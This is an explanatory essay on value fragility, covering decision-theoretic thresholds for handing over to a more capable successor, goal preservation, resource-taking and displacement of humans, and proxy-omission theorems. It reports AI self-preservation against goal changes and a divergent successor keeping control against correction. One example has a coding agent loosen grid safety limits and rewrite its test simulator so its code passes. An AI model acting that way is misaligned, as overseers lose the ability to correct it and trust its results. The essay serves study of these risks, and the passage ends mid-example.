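# Fragility of value: when a more capable successor with slightly different goals is worse than none

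## The claim and the terms it uses

Value fragility is the claim that strong optimization for goals slightly different from the original ones produces outcomes that have little value by the original goals. The claim comes from the debate about artificial intelligence, where many people fear that humanity will build machines more capable than itself, with values close to but not the same as human values. The reasoning applies to any agent that a stronger one could replace, whether a person, a machine or a species.

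An agent with limited abilities has three options. It can keep pursuing its goals itself, hand over to a more capable agent with almost the same goals, or stop and leave no successor, so that nothing steers the world towards any goal. The more capable agent can achieve more, but it will pursue its own goals. If value is fragile, the result can be worse by the first agent's standards than what it would have achieved itself, or even worse than if no agent had acted.

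### Utility, expected value and proxies

The predecessor is the agent that may give way, and the successor is the agent that would take over. Every outcome is judged by the predecessor's goals, so a future the successor values counts as good only if the predecessor would value it too. Capability is how far an agent can move the world towards its goals, whatever they are.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For a robot that cares only about winning at chess, the number could simply be how many games it wins. When the robot does not know which outcome a plan will bring, it can multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results, which gives the plan's expected value:

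$$EV(\text{plan}) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{plan}) \times U(o)$$

A plan with an even chance of 100 wins or 20 wins has an expected value of 60, so the robot should prefer it to a guaranteed 50 wins. Handing over to a successor is usually a gamble like this, because the predecessor cannot be sure what the successor wants. The same calculation gives a break-even probability, and replacement is the better bet when the chance that the successor is faithful is higher than that.

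One reason to suppose that agents have utility functions comes from a theorem in economics, which Steve Omohundro used in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009): an agent that does not act as if it maximized expected utility leaves itself open to losing resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles without ever arriving anywhere better. This gives a very capable agent a reason to make its preferences consistent, but doesn't prove that it will. Nick Bostrom pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent with incoherent beliefs may lose little by keeping them if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. When the predecessor is humanity, "its utility function" is an idealization.

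A mismatch is any difference between the successor's utility function and the predecessor's. People who build a successor to carry on their own aims may give it only a proxy, a utility function that stands in for another and resembles it imperfectly. A school that cares about education but rewards its teachers for test scores is using a proxy. Scores and education may rise together until teachers find ways to raise the scores alone. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes that the harm from optimizing a proxy is usually called Goodhart's law.

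### Why an agent wants its goals to outlast it

Suppose somebody offers to rewrite the chess robot so that it also wants to play checkers. Omohundro argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that the robot would resist, because it values chess and can foresee that its rewritten self would play less of it. It would resist even if it placed no value on staying the same.

An aim like this is instrumental, meaning that the agent pursues it for the sake of something else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the preservation of final goals (the ends an agent values for their own sakes) among the suggested "convergent" instrumental goals, which help with a very wide range of other goals. Omohundro had argued for this in *The basic AI drives* (2008), and Bostrom named it goal-content integrity. Bostrom thought it was in a sense more fundamental than survival.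 Software can copy itself or move to another machine, so the fate of one program matters little as long as something with the same goals keeps running. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes the extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with identical goals might destroy itself to make way for the stronger.

So the argument gives an agent no reason to oppose successors in general. A stronger successor with exactly the same goals may be the best possible outcome for it, but it has reason to fear one whose goals differ, even if it cannot detect the difference. Omohundro expected systems that copy themselves to keep protecting the original, since each would be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of any other system's. He also expected a defeated system to accept new goals that keep some of its old ones if the alternative was complete destruction. This assumes that keeping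 part of the goals keeps part of the value, which the fragility claim denies for some parts.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned goal preservation into mathematics and worked out what it needs. In their model an agent chooses, at every step, both an action in the world and the utility function that its next self will have. It scores each choice at time $t$ by

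$$E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

where $h_k$ is what has happened in the world up to step $k$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A lot hangs on the subscript in $u_t$. If the agent judges the whole future by the utility function it holds now, and correctly predicts what its altered self would do, it makes only harmless changes. If it instead judges each future moment by whatever utility function it will hold by then, its best move is to install one that gives every outcome the top score. Their illustration is a chess-playing program that discovers a bug through which it can set its own utility to 1 forever. Judging by future utility, it uses the bug. Judging by present utility, it leaves the bug alone, because its contented future self would be worse at winning chess. An agent that cannot foresee the effects of rewriting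 itself is indifferent, and may wreck itself by accident. The guarantee also needs perfect rationality: Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that it fails for agents whose rationality has limits.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the inference to goal preservation. They argue that an agent which abandons a goal never neglects a goal it has, because it serves the goal until the change and no longer has it afterward. A critic in the LessWrong thread on the paper replied with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she goes wrong when she makes that decision, because she still wants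 a blue wall and picks an option that guarantees she won't get one. The critic seems right about anyone who cares now about how the wall will look later. An agent that cared only about acting on whatever goal it had at the time would escape the objection, but it would also not care what its successor does.

Even agents like Marian sometimes let their goals change. Bostrom noted that someone may decide to have a child while foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. An agent might adopt keeping promises as a new final goal so that others will make deals with it. An agent with several goals may also give one up to serve the rest. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the related point that staying alive may help with one goal without helping the agent's whole set of goals.

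### Minds that lack one part of human value

In the best-known statement of fragility, humanity is the predecessor. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* credits him with this use of the word "fragile". He thought a good future could be a galactic civilization of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits. If those goals failed to inherit human morals, he expected a dull universe tiled with paperclips.

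Yudkowsky illustrated the claim with imaginary minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one part. One mind lacks boredom, so it finds a single highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they refer to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of these things. He also imagined the converse, a mind that holds every human value except the value of subjective experience. Its discoveries are genuine, but nobody is there to enjoy them, and he thought a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist. He was not quite sure whether such a mind is possible.

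These losses are so large because the value of the other parts depends on the missing one. Friendship is worth a great deal to most people, but much less if the friend does not exist or nobody feels anything. Many human values are not like this. A future without chess, for example, would be only slightly poorer. Yudkowsky acknowledged the difference when he wrote that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", though he thought more than one possible blow would. That claim is weaker than the one people sometimes attribute to him, but it is still a problem for the builder of a successor, who may not know which omissions are harmless.

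Yudkowsky also did not expect a mind without boredom to correct itself, because it would have no reason to see its repetition as a mistake. He thought that most goal-maximizers would explore only as long as it was useful and then exploit the best option they had found, over and over, without developing a taste for novelty. He regarded human boredom, which makes people seek novelty for its own sake, as an accident of evolution.

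The essay alone is weak evidence for the claim. Yudkowsky wrote that the claim relied on 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and that he was stating the conclusion without repeating the argument. The examples are also hand-picked. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's observation that they are rather specific sorts of "slightly different", and what "slightly" should mean remains in dispute. Carlsmith adds that a fair number of people, including some of his friends, hold values on which endless repeated bliss or life in an experience machine would be fine. By Yudkowsky's standard, those values would destroy nearly everything of value.

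### The same claim for any two agents

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, states the claim for any two agents, A and B, so it can apply to two humans as well as to a human and a machine. If their values on reflection differ slightly, one should expect by default that a future optimized very intensely for A's values will be quite low in value by B's. Values on reflection are those an agent would endorse after an idealized process of thinking them through. Carlsmith thinks this notion has fairly serious problems, and he also offers a version that compares two value systems directly instead. That version suits the question of replacement better, because a successor that works hard toward an ill-considered goal does the same damage whether or not it would reject that goal on reflection.

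The words "very intensely" matter because two similar utility functions may rank ordinary options in nearly the same order but differ greatly in how they rank exotic options that only a very capable agent can reach. Carlsmith does not think this proves that every slight difference ends badly.

The definition doesn't specify whether A or B is the human, or which is stronger. If A's values differ slightly from B's, then B's differ slightly from A's, so the letters can be swapped, and a future optimized hard for B's values should be poor by A's. So if an AI's ideal future looks worthless to humans, the AI should find the humans' ideal future worthless too.

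Although the two sides can generally expect to lose equally, their losses may differ in a particular pair, as the mind without boredom suggests. Humans get almost nothing from one experience repeated endlessly. But by that mind's values, a human future full of varied and excellent experiences might fall short only by the difference between the best experience and the excellent ones.

### Complexity, orthogonality and reflection

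Yudkowsky separated fragility from complexity. Human values are complex if no short description captures them. Complexity makes it easy to leave something out, while fragility concerns how much value is lost as a result. Complex values need not be fragile. An agent could value a thousand separate things, each worth a thousandth of the total regardless of the others. If a successor delivered all but one, the agent would lose only 0.1% of the value. A very simple goal can be fragile, since an agent that wants only red spheres gets nothing from a successor that fills the sky with blue ones.

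Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a different claim. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant mind could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If he is right, nobody can rely on a successor to correct its goals just because it is intelligent. But the thesis only concerns which minds are possible, so it would still hold even if slightly wrong goals did no harm. It also doesn't imply that we can't choose a successor's goals. Carlsmith makes this point by comparison with guns, which can shoot at many targets even though we can aim them. The fragility claim adds that only a small range of goals would have good results.

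Carlsmith uses the term "extremely non-convergent reflection" for the claim that two agents with slightly different preferences, desires or ethical convictions would end up, on reflection, with at least somewhat different values. Fragility is a separate claim about what kind of future a set of values leads to, and it can be true even where non-convergence is false.

Whether people would agree on their values after reflection is a separate question from whether those values are fragile. Suppose one sister cares more about honesty and another cares more about kindness, but with enough time to reflect, both would arrive at exactly the same values. Either could then safely leave the future to the other, provided the other reflected first. Now suppose an engineer builds a powerful machine to pursue their shared values but leaves out boredom. The machine optimizes the goals it has by replaying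 one experience forever, and both sisters find the result worthless. Alternatively, the sisters might settle on different values, one wanting sixty gardens and forty libraries and the other the reverse, and each still think the other's ideal future very good.

If both claims are true, small differences of temperament grow into different values, and each side finds the other's future nearly worthless. Carlsmith finds hints of this among human moralists. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, share much with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, but taken to the limit, the first group seeks bliss and the second nothingness. Classical utilitarians might even disagree among themselves about exactly what perfect pleasure consists of. One could reply that most humans would agree after enough reflection, which Carlsmith calls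 a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Even if it is true, it gives no assurance that a successor would agree with us if its reflection does not start from a human mind.

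## When replacement beats carrying on, and when it beats nothing

A predecessor that can't be sure of its successor's goals may still do well to hand over, because a faithful successor could achieve much more. The choice depends on the probability $p$ that the successor is faithful and on the predecessor's utility for four outcomes: carrying on ($S$), a world with no optimizer at all ($N$), a faithful successor ($F$) and a divergent one ($D$).

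### The break-even probability

Handing over has an expected value of $pF + (1-p)D$. It beats carrying on when that is greater than $S$. Subtracting $D$ from both sides gives $p(F-D) > S-D$, so if a faithful successor is better than a divergent one, the predecessor should hand over when

$$p > \frac{S-D}{F-D}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. To compare replacement with having no optimizer at all, put $N$ in place of $S$:

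$$p > \frac{N-D}{F-D}$$

The right baseline depends on what the predecessor can still do. A healthy predecessor can carry on, so it should use $S$. If it is about to die and nobody else can continue its work, it should use $N$. $S$ is usually higher, since a competent predecessor could always choose to do nothing.

In an example with invented numbers, $S = 10$, $N = 2$ and $F = 1000$. If a divergent successor would leave a worthless world, so that $D = 0$, replacement beats carrying on when $p$ is above 1%, and beats nothing when $p$ is above 0.2%. If a divergent successor would do as much harm as a faithful one would do good, so that $D = -1000$, the thresholds rise to 50.5% and 50.1%. In this second case, the choice of baseline hardly matters compared with how bad a divergent successor would be.

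In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) made this kind of calculation with everyone now alive as the predecessor and a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, as the successor. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of disaster is below 97%, so the break-even probability of a good launch is about 3%. If a good launch added only 20 years, the tolerable risk would be 33%.

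The 97% figure depends on assigning the bad outcome a value of zero. If a divergent successor instead kept people alive for 1,400 years in a condition as bad as the good one is good, the tolerable risk would be just under 49%. The 97% figure also depends on counting only people who already exist. Someone who cares equally about future generations has a much larger $S$, because carrying on could mean many more centuries of human life. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said he had left this impersonal perspective for future work.

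$S$ is not a safe option, though. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient rather than to Russian roulette, which a player can decline without losing anything. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day, and other dangerous technologies may arrive. The value of carrying on has to be an average over everything that might happen if the predecessor stays in charge, including the predecessor's decline.

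An AI deciding whether to build a stronger version of itself can make the same calculation. In *Successor alignment*, elifland and niplav use "the successor alignment problem" to mean the problem of making the stronger version share the original's goals. Peter Salib has argued that AIs will not want to improve themselves.

### What greater capability does to the gamble

If the worst a divergent successor can do is leave a worthless world, more capability always makes the gamble more attractive. The break-even probability that the successor is faithful is $S/F$, so one with ten times the potential needs only a tenth of the probability.

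But the same abilities usually serve good and bad ends. A successor that understands biology well enough to cure every disease could also design new ones. Suppose the harm from a divergent successor grows along with the good from a faithful one, so that $D = -cF$ for some positive number $c$. The break-even probability becomes

$$\frac{S + cF}{(1+c)F}$$

and as $F$ grows it approaches $c/(1+c)$. If the possible harm is a tenth of the possible good, the threshold never drops below about 9%, however capable the successor. If the harm is ten times the good, it never drops below about 91%. By that point $S$ hardly matters.

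Only an unusual successor would make $D$ as low as $-1000$. Indifference alone would normally leave $D$ near zero. To do much worse, a successor would have to want roughly the opposite of what the predecessor wants, or have projects that produced enormous amounts of what the predecessor hates.

Greater capability can also increase $D$ before decreasing it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) modelled an AI that optimizes an imperfect proxy for its designer's preferences. An AI that knows nothing about its environment is useless but harmless, because serious damage requires competence. They proved a result they call Goldilocks' Law: even a proxy containing very little information about the designer's preferences can make the AI worth more than this harmless starting point, if its optimization is weak enough. The theorem guarantees only that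 some such proxy exists, so a particular proxy may not have this property. Still, it means that a divergent successor might be an improvement at one level of capability and a disaster at a higher one.

### A successor that certainly diverges

Now suppose the predecessor knows that the successor's goals differ from its own. There is no gamble left, and replacement wins if $D$ is greater than $S$. Set the value of a worthless world at zero. The retained share is then $D/F$, the part of a faithful successor's value that the divergent one still delivers, and replacement beats carrying on when

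$$\frac{D}{F} > \frac{S}{F}$$

If a faithful successor would achieve 100 times as much value as the predecessor could by carrying on, a successor that loses 99% of that value breaks even with the predecessor, and one that loses 95% achieves five times as much. Even a tiny fraction of what a galactic civilization could achieve may be more than everything achievable on one planet. So the loss of most of the potential value isn't enough to show that the predecessor should refuse to be replaced, though people often overlook this.

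Replacement gets worse as successors get stronger only if the retained share falls faster than capability rises. The table gives the value of a divergent successor when $S = 10$, under three made-up assumptions about how quickly the share falls as the potential $F$ grows.

| $F$ as a multiple of $S$ | Share falls as the square root of the multiple | Share falls in proportion to the multiple | Share falls as the square of the multiple |
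|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 |

In the first column of values, the successor wastes 99% of its potential by the last row, but the predecessor is still a hundred times better off than before. In the last column, a stronger successor is always worse.

The share could fall quickly, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom that replays one experience forever. If people see no value in extra copies of that experience, filling a galaxy with them leaves $D$ unchanged while $F$ keeps growing. $D$ is then below $S$ if one experience is worth less than human life as it is now. Someone who values each copy even slightly could reach a different answer for a large enough galaxy. Bounded goals also change the comparison, because they limit how far $F$ can exceed $S$.

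Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* draws the same distinction for proxies. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best achievable outcome minus the value of the outcome that maximizing the proxy produces, or $F - D$ in the notation used here. Actual proxy loss is the value of the status quo minus the value of that same outcome, or $S - D$. Ideal loss can be large while actual loss is negative, and in Neth's example the same proxy makes things better or worse depending on where the world starts.

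Neth also gives a condition, Actual Balance, under which optimizing a proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were. It holds when the status quo has more than the minimum of some feature that the proxy ignores, and reducing that feature to its minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improves. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. If its papers currently have some significance, and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing it, the department will eventually end up worse off. The condition seems plausible for many things people care about, but it depends on the starting point and the value in question, so anyone who uses it to argue against a successor has to show that it holds in that case.

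### Worse than no successor at all

A divergent successor is worse than none only if $D < N$, which is a stricter condition than $D < S$. If $S = 10$ and $N = 2$, a divergent successor worth 5 is worse than letting the predecessor carry on but better than leaving nobody in charge.

The successor can bring the value below $N$ either by creating things that the predecessor considers bad or by destroying or displacing good things that would have existed anyway. If humanity is the predecessor, those good things might include forests, animals and the chance that another intelligent species would one day evolve. Displacement alone can lower the value by at most $N$. In the example it takes the value from 2 to 0, a tiny loss compared with the 1000 that a faithful successor would have produced. If the predecessor values only things that somebody has to make, such as chess games, $N$ is zero and displacement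 can't make the outcome worse than having no successor. Somebody who thinks that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy might even give $N$ a negative value, and would then consider an empty world an improvement.

The usual reason to expect displacement is competition for resources. The things the predecessor values are made of matter and energy that the successor can use for its own goals. If the successor doesn't care about those things, it loses nothing by taking them apart. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this argument mathematically, with humans as the predecessor and an artificial agent as the successor. The model universe is divided into separate regions, one of which humans occupy. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions, and it can use resources from one region to improve another.

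Suppose the agent is indifferent to the human region and can extract more resources there than the work uses up, just as solar panels can eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise get, every optimal plan interferes with the human region. The result also holds for an agent that cares about the region a little, as long as the extra utility elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

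They illustrated this with a toy world in which each region is a string of ones and zeros. The agent wants as many ones as possible. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which permanently scrambles that bit, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. If it doesn't care about the human region and there are enough zeros to fix elsewhere, it burns all the bits there, or all but one. If it does care, it turns some of the bits into ones and burns the rest. Either way it changes the region, so any pattern the inhabitants liked is unlikely to survive.

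Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent that can use resources from both Earth and space will take both. This answers the common reply that a powerful machine could simply go to space, which contains far more energy. Anyone who expects the machine to leave Earth alone has to show that taking Earth's resources would use up more resources than it gained. They think this unlikely, since a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 100 million joules in living matter.

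The model also shows when the argument fails. A successor will keep what is already there if it cares enough about it and likes it roughly as it is. It will also leave the region alone if taking the resources uses up more than it yields. And it may trade with the inhabitants if it gains more from trade than from force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect trade only while the machine is not much more powerful than all of humanity. The model assumes an agent that maximizes utility perfectly, so it can't show how strong a real system has to be before it behaves this way.

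The first of these exceptions matters most when the successor's goals are only slightly different. The general argument about convergent instrumental goals concerns most possible goals, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes that precise with a random agent, whose utility function is randomly generated. Unlike a random agent, a successor that somebody built or raised to share its predecessor's goals probably cares about many of the same things, including some that already exist. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point with a machine that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The machine is misaligned, but that isn't enough to infer that it would disempower humanity. The paper argues that this inference requires "catastrophic underweighting", where the machine places much too little value on avoiding some forms of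 human disempowerment.

Marklund and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion, but they consider successors whose goals are further from the designer's. They compare an AI that acts without any information with one that skilfully maximizes an objective unrelated to the designer's. A humanoid robot with a random neural network for a brain falls over and lies on the floor. A superintelligent robot that maximizes the output of a random neural network might rearrange the whole world in the process. They assume that, in the situations they have in mind, the skilful maximizer does far worse than the uninformed AI, on the grounds that random behaviour rarely achieves anything while most of the exotic outcomes a capable agent could bring about are worthless.

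Their baseline is also not always $N$. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an electricity grid under a proxy that rewards few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. The result could be a catastrophic blackout. If the agent had done nothing, the engineers would have kept running the grid as before, so the blackout is worse than $S$. Whether it is worse than $N$ depends on the value of a grid with no engineers, which may be very low.

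### Taking it back, or waiting

So far the choice has been between replacing the predecessor for good and never replacing it. If the predecessor can take back control, a bad successor does less expected harm. Suppose $D = -1000$, but there is a 90% chance that the predecessor will notice the problem early and return to where it was, with a value of 10. The expected value of a divergent successor rises to $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-1000) = -91$, and the break-even probability drops from 50.5% to about 9%. But a divergent successor has its own goals to protect, and a more capable one is better able to keep control. A predecessor therefore shouldn't assume it could take back control from a strong successor just because it could from a weak one.

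Waiting can also help if it gives the predecessor time to make the successor more faithful. Suppose the successor has a 50% chance of being faithful today and a 60% chance in ten years, with a 5% chance that a disaster destroys the predecessor and its plans in the meantime. With $F = 1000$ and $D = 0$, replacement now is worth 500 and replacement later is worth $0.95 \times 0.6 \times 1000 = 570$, even ignoring what the predecessor achieves while it waits. Waiting is better even though today's 50% chance is fifty times the break-even probability of 1%. With $D = -1000$, replacement now is worth 0 and waiting is worth 190.

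Multiplying $F$ by a million would not change the decision in the first case, because it would multiply both options by a million. A huge prize makes it more important to get the prize eventually, which can be a reason to wait. In Bostrom's more detailed models, too, launching immediately was not always best, even if life after a successful launch were 10,000 times better than life now. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the one-time risk of deploying a superintelligence against the risks that accumulate while humanity waits. According to Bostrom, the best time to deploy in that model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

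In Bostrom's models, the best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little, so it is better to launch at once, or never if the risk is extreme. In most of the cases he considered, the best delay was no more than a few years.

Those delays are short partly because the predecessor he considers is a population of people who are dying. If a treatment cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years with fewer deaths than occur in ten years at today's rates. A species can usually wait longer than its members can, and in an earlier paper Bostrom showed that even very long delays could be best from the impersonal perspective if they made extinction less likely.

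The value of waiting also explains why ideal loss matters to a predecessor that would gain from replacement today. Neth points out that it is worth giving up some utility to pursue the true utility function instead of the proxy, as long as the amount given up is no more than the ideal loss. A successor that loses 99% of a potential 1000 is exactly as good as carrying on, but the predecessor should be willing to give up to 990 for a faithful one.

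A predecessor can also use the time to test its successor's goals. Suppose the test is perfect, and the predecessor carries on by itself if the successor fails. With a 50% chance of a faithful successor, this plan is worth $0.5 \times 1000 + 0.5 \times 10 = 505$. If $D = 0$, that is only slightly better than the 500 the predecessor would get by replacing itself without a test. If $D = -1000$, its best choice without a test is to carry on, which is worth only 10.

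Real tests would be less reliable. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe has an 80% chance of passing each test, so the tests are better at catching terrible systems than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the outcome, because the best plan becomes to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to launch on a fixed date. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study the system itself, so his models often recommend developing it quickly and then pausing before deployment. That advice depends on his assumption about when the progress will come, and the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

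## Successors that lack one of the predecessor's goals

The value of a successor with different goals depends on how those goals differ. It might share every goal but one, like Yudkowsky's mind without boredom. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the rest to extreme values, which can be very bad if people care about one of them. He wrote that, as in the story of King Midas, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot that he needed to eat.

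*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this warning mathematically and shows when the omission is certain to leave people worse off.

### The model

The predecessor in the model is a human designer and the successor is a robot, though the same mathematics fits any pair of agents. The state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, one for each attribute the human cares about. Four assumptions do the work:

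1. The human's utility $U(s)$ is continuous, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
2. Resources are limited. A state is affordable only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ also rises with every attribute.
3. Each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$, a floor that it can't fall through.
4. The robot's utility function depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. It rises with each of those and ignores the rest.

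The robot starts from some state $s^{(0)}$ and moves the world through feasible states until its own utility is as high as possible. The model doesn't specify the route, so the results hold for any optimization method that eventually reaches that maximum.

In the model, only the robot can change the world directly, and the human can change it only through the robot. If the robot never starts, the world stays at $s^{(0)}$ forever, so the two baselines, the predecessor carrying on ($S$) and no optimizer ($N$), both equal $U(s^{(0)})$.

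Neth calls the robot's utility function a subset proxy because it includes only some of the attributes. Other proxies include all the attributes but weigh them wrongly, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* has separate results for these proxies.

### Why the omitted attributes fall to the floor

The first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute it ignores is at its lower bound in that state.

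The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot finished optimizing in a state where some omitted attribute $k$ was still above its floor. It could lower $k$ slightly without changing its utility, which doesn't depend on $k$. That would free resources for a small increase in some attribute $j$ that the robot does care about. The new state is feasible and the robot prefers it, so the robot had not finished optimizing.

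In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah connected this result to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument about an agent that takes resources from the region where humans live.

Economists had already found this problem in employment contracts. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) recounts Holmström and Milgrom's argument for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding them for test scores. Similarly, a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. In both cases, the employer may do better to weaken the incentive for the task it can measure. Similarly, a successor that lacks two of the predecessor's goals may be better than one that lacks only one of them, if the latter would sacrifice the missing goal to pursue the one it kept.

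Pushing a feature to its floor isn't always a loss, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledged. In one of Neth's examples, two features, $x$ and $y$, share a budget, $x + y \le 5$. The predecessor's utility is $x + 2y$, so it values $y$ twice as much as $x$. If neither feature can go below zero, the best state is $x = 0$, $y = 5$. A successor that cares only about $y$ lacks one of the predecessor's goals but produces the same state the predecessor would have chosen.

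### A website that optimizes for two things out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the model with a system that recommends content to a website's users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. The site begins with a chronological or random ranking, which gives it high diversity and well-being.

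Revenue is easy to measure and well-being very hard, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement quality. The designers' utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell got the same result for every pair of the four attributes.

The best achievable state has 5 of each attribute and is worth 20. If no attribute can go below zero and the system gives equal weight to the two attributes in its objective, it ends with about 7.07 of each and no diversity or well-being. That state is worth 14.1, which is 71% of the best possible value.

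Whether the designers regret switching on the successor depends on the site's starting state. A site that started with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being was worth 16, so the change made it worse. A site that started with 3 of everything was worth 12, so the change improved it. A successor can therefore completely ignore half of what the designers care about and still improve on some starting states.

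### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem concerns much larger losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization $u$-costly if it is certain to bring the human's utility down to $u$ or lower in the end. They proved that the following two statements are equivalent:

- For every number $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact.
- For every number $u$, every proxy that omits something, and every attribute $k$ that it omits, there is some number $B$ such that optimization is $u$-costly whenever the floor $b_k$ is below $B$.

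A set of this kind is compact if it includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Here, this roughly means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, it either becomes bad or requires more resources than are available. The floors aren't part of this condition, so it must also hold in directions where some attribute falls forever.

To see why compactness leads to unlimited losses, let $u$ be any level of human utility. The states that the available resources allow and that the human rates at $u$ or above form a compact set, so one of them gives the robot at least as much utility as any other in the set. Lowering the omitted attribute a little from that state frees resources for something the robot wants. If the floor is low enough to allow this step, the new state gives the robot more utility than any state in the set. Since the robot maximizes its utility,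 it ends up outside the set, where the human's utility is below $u$. This holds for every $u$, provided that the floor is low enough.

Compactness fails in the example with the budget $x + y \le 5$ and the utility $x + 2y$. The predecessor is always willing to give up 2 units of $x$ for 1 unit of $y$, and each such trade saves resources. It would accept $x = -196$ for $y = 100$. Sacrificing $x$ therefore never becomes a bad deal, and a successor that ignores $x$ does no harm.

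Most goals are probably not like this, because people tend to value each unit of something less as they get more of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that compactness holds if attributes contribute separately to both utility and resource use, each extra unit of an attribute takes at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The Alignment Newsletter lists these conditions together with a sufficiently low floor, and describes the result as worse than not using the AI system at all.

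*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) assumes that cost rises with every attribute, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected in a published report that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work". In the second theorem, the cost assumption means that making an omitted attribute worse always frees some resources, however bad it already is. A farmer can save money by giving hens less space, so up to a point more misery means cheaper eggs. But making the hens as miserable as possible would take effort and produce no more eggs. A successor indifferent to hens would stop at the level of misery that made eggs cheapest, which may be far from the worst level possible.

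The website example has this feature too. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up the system's attention and space instead of freeing them. The model fits the example only if well-being can't fall below zero, in which case the losses are limited.

### A loss that depends on where you start

Neth, whose *Against Proxy Optimization* is forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, accepts the theorems but doubts that compactness explains why optimizing a proxy does harm. He works with two features, which could be happiness ($x$) and beauty ($y$). True utility is $x + y$, neither feature can be negative, and a state is affordable if

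$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

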